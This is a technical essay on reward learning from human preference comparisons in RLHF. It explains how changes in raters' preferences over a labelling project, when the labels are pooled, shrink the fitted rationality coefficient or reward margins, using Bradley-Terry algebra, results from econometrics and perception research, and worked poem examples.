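# How changing preferences are mistaken for rater noise in reward learning

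## How comparisons become rewards, and what the rationality coefficient measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for what makes an output good, as with most conversation and prose. They show people pairs of outputs and record which one each person prefers. They then fit a reward model to those choices, which is a program that gives higher scores to outputs people tend to prefer. Finally, they train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly while keeping it close to the model they started from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the method "both powerful and fragile", because the reward comes from human judgement or from a learned stand-in for it.

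The fitting step needs a statistical model of how people choose. The usual model assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed, but that they sometimes pick the answer they like less by mistake. A single number, the rationality coefficient β, sets how much of this error the model assumes. If preferences change while the labels are being collected, the resulting inconsistency can only enter the fit as error.

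### From one choice to a probability

In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert shows two answers, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Answer A rhymes consistently and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. Answer B rhymes loosely and jokes about a three-second memory. No fact settles which poem is better, so the raters' choices are the only evidence.

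Suppose a rater who prefers A to B compares them a hundred times, with long enough gaps to forget each earlier answer, and picks A 88 times. The Bradley-Terry model turns frequencies like this into scores. Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, long before RLHF, and Bradley and Terry proposed it again in 1952, according to *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026).

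The derivation is short. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook behind the course, starts by giving each answer a positive strength $p$. The chance that A wins is A's share of the two strengths, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$, so an answer with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times in four. A neural network can output negative numbers too, so it is convenient to write each strength as an exponential. With β included, $p = e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $p_A$ then gives

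$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A-r_B)\big).$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The quantity inside the brackets, β times the reward difference, is the margin, which equals the log-odds of choosing A.

| Margin | Chance of choosing A | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
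| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

The goldfish rater therefore has a margin of about 2. If the reward difference is fixed at 1, β alone determines how often the rater picks the better answer. The rater picks it 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and about 95% when β is 3. As β grows without limit, the error rate approaches zero.

The same formula extends beyond pairs. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of each option is proportional to $e^{\beta r}$. This is the Boltzmann-rational model, and a comparison is the case with two options. A demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done, and switching off a robot is a choice against letting it run. The paper also gives a reason for the exponential. If we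 assume only that a person's choices are, on average, within some slack of the best available, then the distribution with the most entropy, meaning the one that adds the least extra structure, is the Boltzmann one. More slack means a lower β.

A second derivation of the formula makes the fixed-preference assumption easier to see. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) starts from a person who perceives each option's value with a random disturbance and picks whichever looks best. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those above, with β multiplying the true value before the disturbance is added. On this reading, each answer is a new draw of noise around a fixed value.

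### Comparisons fix a product, not its two factors

Fitting works by maximum likelihood: among all possible reward functions, pick the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. In the form that Lambert gives, the loss for one comparison is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}\big),$$

and training adjusts the network to lower its average over the dataset. There is no β in it.

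When one pair has many labels, the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the observed frequency, so 88 choices out of 100 give a fitted margin of log(88/12), or 1.99. Real datasets rarely contain a hundred labels for one pair. The reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, learns from many different pairs at once, so what it learns about rhyme in one poem carries over to the next. But the data still provide only frequencies of choice, and a frequency determines only a margin.

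Comparisons therefore can't determine the reward's zero point or its scale. The arbitrary zero point is harmless, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every difference unchanged. The scale is arbitrary because multiplying β by any positive number and dividing all the rewards by that number leaves β times each reward difference unchanged. A β of 2 with a reward difference of 1, a β of 1 with a difference of 2, and a β of one half with a difference of 4 all predict that the goldfish rater picks A 88% of the time. With the other rewards rescaled to match, their predictions for every other pair are also the same. No number of further comparisons can distinguish these combinations, because their likelihoods are equal on every possible dataset.

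A second rater picks A only 73% of the time, which gives a margin of 1, half the first rater's. The second rater may have the same taste but be more careless, or may be just as careful but see less difference between the poems. If the second rater's margins are half as large on every pair they both judge, the two explanations fit equally well, because a less consistent rater and a flatter reward produce the same choice probabilities. The data do determine the shape of the reward. If the second rater's margins are half as large for poems but just as large for recipes, no single change in β can account for the difference.

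To get separate values for β and the reward, researchers have to add a constraint that the comparisons don't supply. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer how much a user cares about each of several known qualities of a text, along with a temperature, which is 1/β. They require the weights on the qualities to add up to 1, which fixes the scale and gives the temperature a definite value relative to that convention. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) models a crowd of workers who all judge the same items, each with a personal β between −1 and 1, and also needs a constraint to pick out one solution. But if all the workers share one reward, their judgments show how consistent they are relative to each other, which a single rater's data cannot. One can then say that one worker is twice as consistent as another without knowing either β in absolute terms. This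 conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption that the workers share a reward.

The more freely β can vary, the less the choices reveal about the reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets β differ from pair to pair, on the idea that people attend more closely to some comparisons than to others. Any reward function that puts each compared pair in the right order then fits perfectly, because each pair's β can be set to the observed log-odds divided by the proposed reward difference. The choices therefore don't determine the sizes of the reward differences. If raters may also have default leanings unrelated to reward, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left, the choices don't determine even the order, and every reward function fits. The paper proves that Bayesian priors, larger networks and more labels of the same passive kind don't help.

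### Three ways of setting β

For language models, developers usually fix β at 1, most often by leaving it out of the formula. The scale then becomes part of the reward, so a margin is the difference between two scores, and inconsistent labels bring the fitted scores closer together. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), one of the founding papers of the method, also fixes β at 1 but assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, however large the margin. These random errors remain equally likely at any margin, whereas the errors β describes in the Bradley-Terry model become rarer as the margin grows.

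Researchers can change the scale of the rewards that such a fit produces. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, shifted and rescaled their reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs, to keep the scale consistent across training. A reward of 1.5 from one laboratory's model is therefore not comparable with 1.5 from another's.

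Setting β by hand is more common in robotics and in work that combines several types of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier researchers had often picked one value by rule of thumb and used it for both demonstrations and comparisons, though a demonstration can be much harder to give well. More recently, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each label. They had a language model estimate how likely it was that a cognitive bias lay behind each choice, and lowered β where bias seemed likely so that those choices counted for less. Because these values come from the language model and not from the choices, the method avoids the problem with pair-by-pair multipliers, but it depends on the language model's judgment.

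The remaining practice is to measure β. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a calibration task in which the researchers chose the reward and told the person what it was. In their simulated version, a route crosses a grid of coloured cells, and each colour has a known value. Only β is then unknown, so fitting it measures how steeply the choices respond to differences in reward. They used four such rewards, with five queries for each, and then applied the estimate to the real task, where the reward was unknown. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, β cannot be identified without a calibration reward of this kind.

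The method makes the awkward assumption that people are as consistent about a reward somebody assigned to them as about their own tastes. The method is also hard to picture in the goldfish example. One could tell a rater to award a point per rhyme, but counting rhymes is a different activity from liking a poem. Ghosal and colleagues say they favoured simplicity over practicality because they wanted to find out whether a good estimate of β matters.

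So the same inconsistency appears as a low β if something fixes the scale of the reward, and as small reward differences if β is set to 1 by convention. "These raters have low rationality" and "these raters barely distinguish the two answers" may describe the same dataset under different conventions.

### Noise, drift and pooling

All of this assumes there is one reward to find. Rater noise is variation in a person's answers to the same comparison while the underlying preference stays the same. The goldfish rater, for example, prefers A throughout but picks B by mistake 12 times in 100. Preference drift is a change over time, gradual or sudden, in the reward that the person's choices express. A rater who comes to find the neat rhymes cloying, and now prefers B, has drifted. If a rater makes more slips at the end of a shift because they are tired, that is added noise, since their preferences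 haven't changed.

Kaufmann and colleagues cite a project in which screened labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If those labelers had all shared one reward and every pair of answers had had the same margin, each labeler would have picked the better answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.6. But some of them surely wanted different things, and we cannot tell from the agreement rate how much of the disagreement came from mistakes and how much from different preferences.

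The standard model assumes drift away in a place that is easy to miss. For a dataset of comparisons numbered $i$, in which raters chose $a_i$ over $b_i$, the likelihood is

$$\prod_i \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(a_i)-r(b_i)\,]\big).$$

The reward in this model does not depend on time. Fitting one such model to labels from different times is called pooling. The likelihood is a product with one factor per label, so shuffling the dates would not change the fit. Suppose a rater picks answer A in each of the first 88 sessions, changes her mind, and picks B in each of the last 12. Her labels give the same fitted margin between A and B as those of a rater who prefers A throughout but picks B by mistake in 12 sessions scattered among the 100.

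*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) replaces $r(a)$ with $r(a,t)$, the reward at time $t$, and observes that under the ordinary model, changes in preferences over time "appear as label noise". The causes it lists include new information, social influence and changes in who is answering the questions. If younger raters replace older ones, the labels shift just as they would if everyone's preferences had drifted together, even though no individual has changed.

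Son and colleagues studied simulated drift, so their work doesn't establish how often preferences change enough to matter during a real labelling project. There are reasons to expect some drift. Lambert's lecture lists drift "during and after labeling" among the ways people's preferences break the axioms that would justify a single utility function. Raters may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a chooser with a constant β whose estimate of the reward improves over time, and notes that Boltzmann rationality is not by itself a model of learning. A rater whose early answers came from a poor estimate of the reward was not necessarily careless.

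Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, go further and let the reward depend on a person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions, which the AI system can influence. Their main concern is which of a person's successive preferences the system ought to serve. The statistical problem comes earlier, because nobody can choose between the old preference and the new one until the fit shows that the preference changed.

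### The objective that uses the reward

Once developers have a reward model, they train the AI system against it. Write π for the system in training, which assigns a probability to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the one from which this training starts. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

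where the average runs over prompts and over the system's own answers, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. The penalty keeps the system close to the kinds of answer on which raters gave their judgements, since the reward model's scores become unreliable further away. It also protects qualities, coherence for instance, that the starting model already had and the reward model may not score.

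Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers have dropped the penalty, mostly in training where a program can check the answer or where the model works through long tasks with tools. The penalty matters more when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, because such rewards are easier to over-optimize.

Ziegler and colleagues, like much of the literature, call the KL coefficient β, and Shen and colleagues use τ for their temperature. From here on, β always means the rationality coefficient and τ always means the KL coefficient, even where a source uses them differently. "Drift" always means change in people's preferences, though RLHF researchers also use the word for a model's movement away from its reference model.

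The two coefficients, β and τ, are connected through the reward. Fitting the reward function sets the margin between two answers' scores, and the objective weighs that margin against τ. A fit to pooled labels uses one reward function and at most one β to describe people who may have wanted different things in March and in September. If their preferences did change, how does that affect β and the margins?

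## Why pooling labels from different times lowers the fitted coefficient

When a preference grows or fades during a labelling project, the pooled fit usually gives a margin smaller than the average of the true margins. The fit averages choice probabilities rather than margins, and the logistic curve flattens towards 0% and 100%. A period of strong preference therefore raises the average probability less than an equally long period of weak preference lowers it. This shrinkage is certain in two broad cases, but in others it doesn't happen, and the fitted margin can even have the wrong sign.

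The effect follows algebraically from the Bradley-Terry model, but the evidence about how large it is comes from simulations in economics and perception research, not from real preference labels.

### From many margins to one

The argument has three premises:

1. At time $t$ the rater picks A with probability $\sigma(m_t)$, where $m_t=\beta\,[r_t(A)-r_t(B)]$. The reward may change with time, but β does not, so the rater is no more careless in September than in March.
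2. The fitted model has one reward per answer and no time variable. It therefore has a single margin for the pair, $\hat m$.
3. Maximum likelihood sets $\hat m$ so that $\sigma(\hat m)$ equals the share of all the labels that went to A.

If there are many labels, spread evenly over $T$ periods, it follows that

$$\sigma(\hat m)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma(m_t).$$

A period that supplied more labels than the others would count for more.

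The first premise is an idealization, since real raters surely vary in care as well as in taste. The second describes ordinary practice, though few people state it. *Consistent Estimation in Logit Models Using Historical Choices as Practical Consideration Set* (Guevara, 2026) is an exception. It lists as a formal condition that the choice probabilities, and the parameters behind them, stay constant across a person's repeated choices. The third premise is exact when the model fits a separate margin for the pair. A neural network that shares its parameters among thousands of pairs matches the frequencies only approximately.

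If the rater in the goldfish poem example prefers A with a margin of 3 in the first half of the project and 1 in the second half, she picks A 95.3% of the time at first and 73.1% later. Over the whole project she picks A 84.2% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of log(0.842/0.158), or 1.67. Her average margin is 2, and a rater with a constant margin of 2 would pick A 88.1% of the time.

The shrinkage factor $c$ is the fitted margin divided by the average margin, here 1.67/2, or 0.84. The fit reduces either β or the reward difference by 16%, depending on which one is left free.

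Collecting more labels doesn't correct the lowered margin. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use the same average for raters whose judgement depends on their state while they work, for example under prolonged distress. They argue that if these effects are independent and centred on a stable preference, they "act like additional label noise", which matters less as the dataset grows. This is true of sampling error. But if the margins are centred on the stable preference, as 3 and 1 are centred on 2, a larger dataset only estimates the 84.2% more precisely, and the fitted margin is still 1.67 with infinitely many labels.

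The result would be the same if the reward difference had instead stayed constant and β had fallen to a third of its early value because the rater got tired. The margins would again be 3 and then 1, and the fit would again be 1.67. Any variation in the margin produces this shrinkage, so the pooled frequency alone can't identify what caused the variation.

### Two guarantees

Suppose first that the rater prefers A throughout, by varying amounts, so that every $m_t$ is positive. Above zero the logistic curve is concave. It keeps rising, but its slope, $\sigma(m)\,[1-\sigma(m)]$, shrinks as $m$ grows, so a straight line joining two points on this part of the curve lies below it. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the probabilities, $\sigma(\hat m)$, is therefore lower than the probability at the average margin, $\sigma(\bar m)$, and so $\hat m<\bar m$. Every probability is above 50%, so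 their average is too, and $\hat m$ is positive. The fitted margin therefore lies strictly between zero and the true average. If the rater prefers B throughout, swapping the names of the answers gives the same result.

This covers a lot of ordinary drift. People often come to like something more or less than they did without reversing their ranking.

The other guarantee allows reversals but asks for balance. Suppose the margins lie symmetrically around a positive average, so that for every period at $\bar m+d$ there is one at $\bar m-d$. The average probability over such a pair of periods is

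$$\frac{\sigma(\bar m+d)+\sigma(\bar m-d)}{2}=\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac{\sinh\bar m}{\cosh\bar m+\cosh d},$$

where $\sinh x=(e^x-e^{-x})/2$ and $\cosh x=(e^x+e^{-x})/2$. Only $\cosh d$ depends on the drift. It is smallest when $d$ is zero, where the whole expression equals $\sigma(\bar m)$, and it grows as $d$ moves away from zero in either direction. A larger $d$ therefore pulls the average probability down towards one half, but never to one half or below it. Symmetric drift consists of such pairs of periods, so its pooled probability also lies between one half and $\sigma(\bar m)$. The fitted margin keeps its sign and shrinks.

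The shrinkage can be severe when the preference reverses. A rater with a margin of 5 in the first half and −1 in the second also has an average margin of 2. She picks A 99.3% of the time in the first half and 26.9% in the second. Pooling the halves gives 63.1% and a fitted margin of 0.54, about a quarter of the average, even though she had a clear preference in each half.

### Drift that follows a bell curve

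If the margins follow a normal distribution with mean $\bar m$ and standard deviation $s$, the guarantee for symmetric drift applies, and a simple formula gives the size of the effect:

$$c\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}.$$

The derivation replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape and is easier to average. Matching the two curves' slopes at zero gives $\Phi(\lambda m)$ with $\lambda^2=\pi/8$. This is the probability that a standard normal disturbance falls below $\lambda m$. If $m$ also varies normally, with mean $\bar m$ and standard deviation $s$, its variation adds to the disturbance and raises the total variance from 1 to $1+\lambda^2s^2$. Dividing by the new standard deviation gives an average probability of $\Phi\big(\lambda\bar m/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2s^2}\big)$. Converting back to a logistic curve leaves $\bar m$ multiplied by $c=1/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2s^2}$.

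This approximation is familiar in machine learning from MacKay's *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, which averages a classifier's output over the uncertainty in its parameters. The integral is the same here, but the spread reflects what the rater wanted at different times rather than the modeller's uncertainty.

| Standard deviation of the margin, $s$ | Shrinkage factor, $c$ |
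|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.47 |

Small fluctuations barely lower the fitted margin, but with an average margin of 2 and an $s$ of 2, the rater actually prefers B about one sixth of the time, and the formula gives a fitted margin of 1.25. Numerical integration gives nearly the same value, 1.24. The approximation is worse for very large margins, where it overstates the shrinkage.

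### Where the shrinkage fails

When drift is neither one-sided nor symmetric, the fitted margin is not guaranteed to have the same sign as the average margin. Suppose the rater briefly becomes very keen on neat rhymes. In one fifth of the sessions her margin for A is 5, and in the other four fifths it is −1, a mild preference for B. Her average margin is 0.2 in favour of A. But she picks A 99.3% of the time in the first group of sessions and 26.9% of the time in the rest, which pools to 41.4% and gives a fitted margin of −0.35, in favour of B.

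The reversal happens because a fifth of the labels can't contribute more than a fifth to the frequency, however strongly the rater feels. If the margin during the craze were 50 instead of 5, the average margin would rise to 9.2, while the fitted one would barely move, to −0.34. The fit gives the wrong answer if the goal is to maximize the rater's average reward over time, but the right one if the goal is to choose the answer she prefers in most sessions.

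Skewed drift can also inflate the fitted margin. If the margin is 1 in four fifths of the sessions and −3 in the rest, the average is again 0.2, but the pooled frequency is 59.4% and the fitted margin is 0.38, nearly twice the average. In both examples the average is close to zero, so a lopsided distribution easily outweighs it.

Drift lowers the fitted coefficient relative to the average margin over the whole period, but the coefficient can still rise above its starting value. Suppose the preference strengthens from a margin of 1 in the first half to 3 in the second. The pooled fit is 1.67, the same as when the margin fell from 3 to 1, because the order of the labels doesn't affect the fit. This is below the average margin of 2, but a team that had fitted the first half alone would have found a margin of 1, so it would see the coefficient rise as the later labels came in.

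When the rater's margin falls from 3 to 1, the fitted coefficient drops from 3 to 1.67. Of that 1.33 drop, 1 reflects the rater caring less on average, and the remaining 0.33 comes from pooling.

### The date as an omitted variable

Statisticians know this effect as a consequence of omitting a variable from a regression. The date influences the choice, but the model leaves it out, which changes the coefficients of the remaining variables. In ordinary linear regression, omitting a variable that is uncorrelated with the remaining ones does not bias their coefficients, but in logistic regression it can.

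Freedman (2008), in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression*, proved that pooling subjects lowers the estimated odds multiplier even when treatment has the same effect on everyone. He considered an experiment in which treatment multiplies every subject's odds of success by the same number λ, greater than 1, but the subjects start from different odds. He averaged the success probabilities over the subjects, with and without treatment, and calculated the odds multiplier from the two averages. This pooled multiplier is always between 1 and λ.

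His result applies to raters if months take the place of subjects. Suppose that in March the raters pick a plain poem over a jokey rival 10% of the time, and that adding rhymes to the plain poem raises this to 50%. By September they have tired of the joke, and they pick the plain poem 50% of the time without rhymes and 90% with them. In both months the rhymes multiply the odds by 9. But if the developers pool equal numbers of labels from the two months, the figures are 30% without rhymes and 70% with them, and the multiplier is (7/3)/(3/7), or about 5.4. In log-odds, the effect of rhyme falls from 2.20 to 1.69. The coefficient for rhyme shrank because the raters' taste for the joke changed, even though their taste for rhyme did not.

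The proof, which Freedman credits to Russ Lyons, again uses concavity. If a subject's chance of success without treatment is $x$, multiplying the odds by λ gives a new chance of

$$h(x)=\frac{\lambda x}{1+(\lambda-1)x}.$$

When λ is above 1, this curve is concave, so the average of the new chances is lower than the new chance computed from the average $x$. The pooled multiplier is therefore less than λ. It is still above 1 because treatment raises every subject's chance, and so raises the average.

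Freedman treated the smaller number as the right one. He thought an experimenter would naturally want the population's log-odds difference, computed from average probabilities, and objected that the logistic coefficient overestimates it. In his simulated experiments with 5,000 subjects, where the logistic model was deliberately wrong, the coefficient averaged 1.134 while the true population difference was 0.939. The average margin and the pooled margin differ in the same way, but here the complaint is that the pooled margin is too small. Both margins are legitimate. The pooled margin describes how often people chose A over the whole period, and the average margin describes how firmly they preferred it at the time. Someone who takes a pooled coefficient as a measure of how reliably the raters followed their preferences is mistaking the pooled margin for the average margin.

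Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, retraces an older argument by Yatchew and Griliches (1985) that gives the size of the effect. Picture each choice as a sum of influences plus a random disturbance, where the person picks A if the total is positive. When the analyst leaves out one of the influences, its variation becomes part of the disturbance. The logistic model always assumes a disturbance with a variance of π²/3, or 3.29, so it can represent a larger one only by making the other coefficients smaller. If the omitted influence has variance $s^2$, they shrink by a factor of about

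$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2/3.29}}.$$

This has the same form as the formula for normal drift, except that the coefficient of $s^2$ is 0.30 instead of 0.39. The value 0.30 comes from matching the variance of the logistic distribution, while 0.39 comes from matching the slope of the logistic curve at zero.

Cramer then ran 100 simulations of 3,000 choices each, in which two unrelated, normally distributed variables and the disturbance each had a variance of 3.29. He fitted the model with both variables and again with only the first. Without the second variable, the first variable's coefficient fell on average to 0.665 of its value in the full model. The Yatchew-Griliches factor for this design is about 0.70, and the formula for normal drift gives 0.66.

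He also varied the shape of the omitted variable while keeping its variance the same. With skewed variables the factor was 0.68 or 0.69, close to the normal case, and the coefficient never changed sign. The factor was lowest, at 0.61, when the omitted variable took two values, each half of the time. This corresponds to a sudden change in preferences halfway through the project, which shrinks the coefficient more than gradual, bell-shaped drift with the same variance. A reversal like the one in the rhyme-craze example is much less of a risk for a coefficient estimated from thousands of different comparisons than for a single pair with an average margin near zero, if the drift is unrelated to what those comparisons contain.

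Omitting the second variable barely changed the first variable's average effect on the choice probabilities. Cramer calculated how much a small change in the first variable altered the predicted probability, averaged over the sample, and the model without the second variable gave 1.001 times the answer of the full model. In one typical run, the omission moved the predictions closer to 50% and reduced their standard deviation from 0.35 to 0.17. The logistic curve is steeper near 50%, so a smaller coefficient there has the same effect on the probability as a larger one further out. Similarly, a pooled reward model can correctly predict how people chose on average over the whole period while misjudging how consistently they chose at any given time.

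All of these results hold only if the omitted influence is unrelated to the variables that remain in the model. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) notes that unrelated omitted differences between people always pull the pooled coefficients towards zero, but that the direction of the bias is unpredictable once those differences are correlated with a variable in the model. In its example of smoking and drinking, the pooled coefficient can fall below the true one even when a taste for risk makes people do both, which might be expected to exaggerate the link.

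The same thing can happen in a labelling project if the mix of answers changes along with the raters. In the example of the worn-out joke, suppose the developers tested only plain poems in March and only rhyming ones in September. The pooled data would show 10% without rhymes and 90% with them, an odds multiplier of 81 instead of 9. If they had tested the rhyming poems in March and the plain ones in September, both figures would be 50%, and rhyme would seem to make no difference. When a team keeps comparing outputs from its newest model, the answers change over time too, so the team can't rely on the shrinkage results without checking that they apply.

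### Scale in discrete choice models

Economists and marketing researchers who model choices between products or travel routes use a parameter called the scale, which corresponds to β here. Hess (2026) explains in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* that an analyst can fix the scale and estimate every coefficient, or fix one coefficient, such as that of cost, and estimate the scale. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, warned marketing researchers that two datasets from people with identical preferences will give coefficients of different sizes if the datasets contain different amounts of error. They proposed a test that treats a difference in scale and a difference in preferences as separate hypotheses.

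Suppose a researcher compares a reward model trained on a week of labels with one trained on a year of labels. If raters' preferences varied during the year around the same average, the second model's coefficients will be smaller. If they are all smaller by about the same factor, a researcher using a scaling test would mistakenly attribute the difference to error variance, even though every rater was as consistent as before.

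Some researchers had fitted models in which each person has a random scale as well as random tastes, hoping to separate the two. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose argue that this can't work, because the choices identify only the product of scale and taste. Even if only the scale varies in the fitted model, the variation may come from differences in taste that the model was too rigid to represent. The analyst may then wrongly conclude that people want the same things and differ only in how consistently they choose. Hess and Rose write about differences between people, but a reward model with no time variable is similarly too rigid to represent changes in taste over time.

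Pooling groups that differ in their amount of error can shrink a coefficient or even give it the wrong sign. Duxbury and Wertsching found that the wrong sign can occur when coefficients are pooled across social networks with unequal error variances, according to Gotthardt and Steglich (2026) in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*.

### A drifting criterion in perception

The closest simulation of the whole mechanism comes from perception research. In a typical experiment, a person sees a faint stimulus repeatedly and each time gives one of two answers, such as left or right. The standard account is that the person compares the evidence with an internal threshold, called the decision criterion, and answers according to which side the evidence falls on. Researchers usually assume that the criterion stays fixed throughout the session.

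In *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025) simulated choices made with a shifting criterion. They generated five datasets, each with 50 artificial observers who made 5,000 choices. The log-odds of an answer were 1.25 times the strength of the stimulus plus the current value of the criterion. On each trial, the criterion equaled a fixed fraction of its previous value plus a small random amount. The datasets differed in the size of these random changes and in how long their effects lasted. The previous answer had no influence on the next one, so its true weight was zero.

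They then analysed the choices as if the criterion had been constant. The fitted slope was below 1.25, and stronger fluctuations lowered it further, even though the observers were equally sensitive in all five datasets. This slope measures how steeply the choices respond to the evidence, as β measures how steeply a rater's choices respond to reward. D-prime, a common measure of sensitivity based on how often a person is right and how often they raise a false alarm, was 1.09 with a constant criterion and lower with a fluctuating one, even though the analysis recovered the criterion's average position accurately.

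The analysis also made the observers seem to repeat their previous answers, although they had no such habit. A slowly drifting criterion is nearly the same on two consecutive trials, so an observer who has just answered "left" probably still has a criterion that favours "left". A regression that includes the previous answer but not the drifting criterion gives that answer a positive weight, because it is correlated with the omitted criterion.

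To correct both errors, Vloeberghs and colleagues built a model that estimates the criterion's path along with the slope and combines information across people. They tested it on simulated observers whose tendency to repeat themselves had a true weight of 0.5. When they fitted the model with a constant criterion, it overestimated this weight and underestimated the slope. When they let the criterion vary, both estimates agreed with the true values, even for data simulated with a constant criterion. In a further test with only 500 choices per observer, the estimated and true paths had an average correlation above 0.83. These results are strong evidence that the slope was underestimated because the model left out the fluctuation, but weaker evidence that the method would work on real people, since the simulated criterion followed the kind of process that the model assumes.

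They also fitted the model to an existing experiment in which 20 people each made 2,790 choices. The fraction of the criterion that carried over from one trial to the next ranged from 0.81 to 0.96, and the variance of the nudges from 0.05 to 0.35. For a person near the middle of both ranges, with a fraction of 0.9 and a variance of 0.2, the criterion would have a standard deviation of about 1.03 on the log-odds scale. The formula for normal drift then gives a $c$ of roughly 0.84, so fluctuations of a realistic size could make people look about 16% less sensitive than they are.

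For a single pair of answers, a drifting criterion and a drifting preference are mathematically the same, because each adds a changing amount to a constant margin. With carry-over fractions between 0.81 and 0.96, half of any shift in the criterion disappears within about 3 to 17 trials, whereas a taste in poetry may take months to change. This difference in speed doesn't affect the shrinkage, because the pooled fit ignores order and only the spread of the margins matters. The false habit of repeating answers, however, depends on neighbouring trials being alike.

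Perception researchers control the stimulus and know its strength on every trial, so the slope has a definite scale and they can say that 1.25 was the correct value. Preference labels provide no such scale for judging the coefficient. Perception researchers also treat a shifting criterion as a bias to remove, whereas a shifting preference is part of what the reward model is supposed to learn.

A criterion shift and a change in taste also differ once there are many pairs. A criterion shift adds the same amount to every choice. In a labelling task, it would be a growing habit of picking the answer on the left, whatever the answers contain. Vloeberghs and colleagues' model can track such a habit, but it holds the weights on everything else constant, and they leave changing weights to future work. A rater who is losing her taste for rhyme has no growing preference for the left or the right. If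 the rhyming poem appears on each side equally often, her change of taste pushes the model's criterion one way on some trials and the other way on the rest. It lowers the margin where the better-rhymed poem was ahead, raises it where that poem was behind, and doesn't change it where the poems rhyme equally well.

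## Which reward margins shrink, and which comparisons pay for it

A rater who tires of rhyme still wants poems to be on topic, so her reward margins change for some comparisons but not others. A model fit to her labels from before and after the change can go wrong in two ways. In uniform compression, it shrinks every margin by the same factor, including margins that never changed. In uneven compression, it shrinks only the margins that drifted. The same labels can produce either result, depending on how freely the model can change one margin without changing the rest.

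### One set of labels, two fits

From here on, A and B refer to comparisons instead of answers. In comparison A, one poem is about the goldfish and the other changes the subject to sharks. In comparison B, one poem rhymes neatly and the other loosely. The true β is always 1. The rater's margin for the goldfish poem over the shark poem is 2 throughout the project. Her margin for the neat poem over the loose one is 2 in the first half and −2 in the second. Both comparisons have the same number of labels, spread evenly over time.

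Suppose the developers fitted a reward function to the first half of the labels, and it gives a reward difference of 2 for both comparisons. They then hold it fixed and fit a single β to all the labels. Because the reward differences are equal, the model must predict the same frequency, σ(2β), for both comparisons. The rater picked the goldfish poem 88.1% of the time and the neat poem 50% of the time, an average of 69.0%. The log-odds of 69.0% are 0.80, so β is about 0.40, and both margins become 0.8.

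If the developers instead leave β at 1 and fit a free reward difference for each comparison, each margin matches its own frequency.

| | True margin, first half | True margin, second half | Share of labels for the first poem | Fitted margin, one β | Fitted margin, free rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison A | 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.8 | 2 |
| Comparison B | 2 | −2 | 50% | 0.8 | 0 |

The fit with one β understates the reward margin in comparison A by 60%, although nothing about that comparison changed. In comparison B it favours the neat poem, which the rater now rejects about seven times in eight. Anyone reading the β of 0.40 would conclude that she had become careless about everything. If the rewards are also free to vary, she looks like a reliable judge who doesn't care about rhyme, although she cared about it in both halves.

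The free fit is better by the usual measure, average loss per label. Its loss is 0.53, compared with 0.62 for the fit with one β and 0.69 for coin flips. A model that also used the dates would reach 0.37.

With a single β, how much the stable margins shrink depends on how common drift is. If only one comparison in ten behaves like comparison B and the rest like comparison A, the fitted β is 0.84, and every stable margin shrinks by 16% because of an unrelated change in taste.

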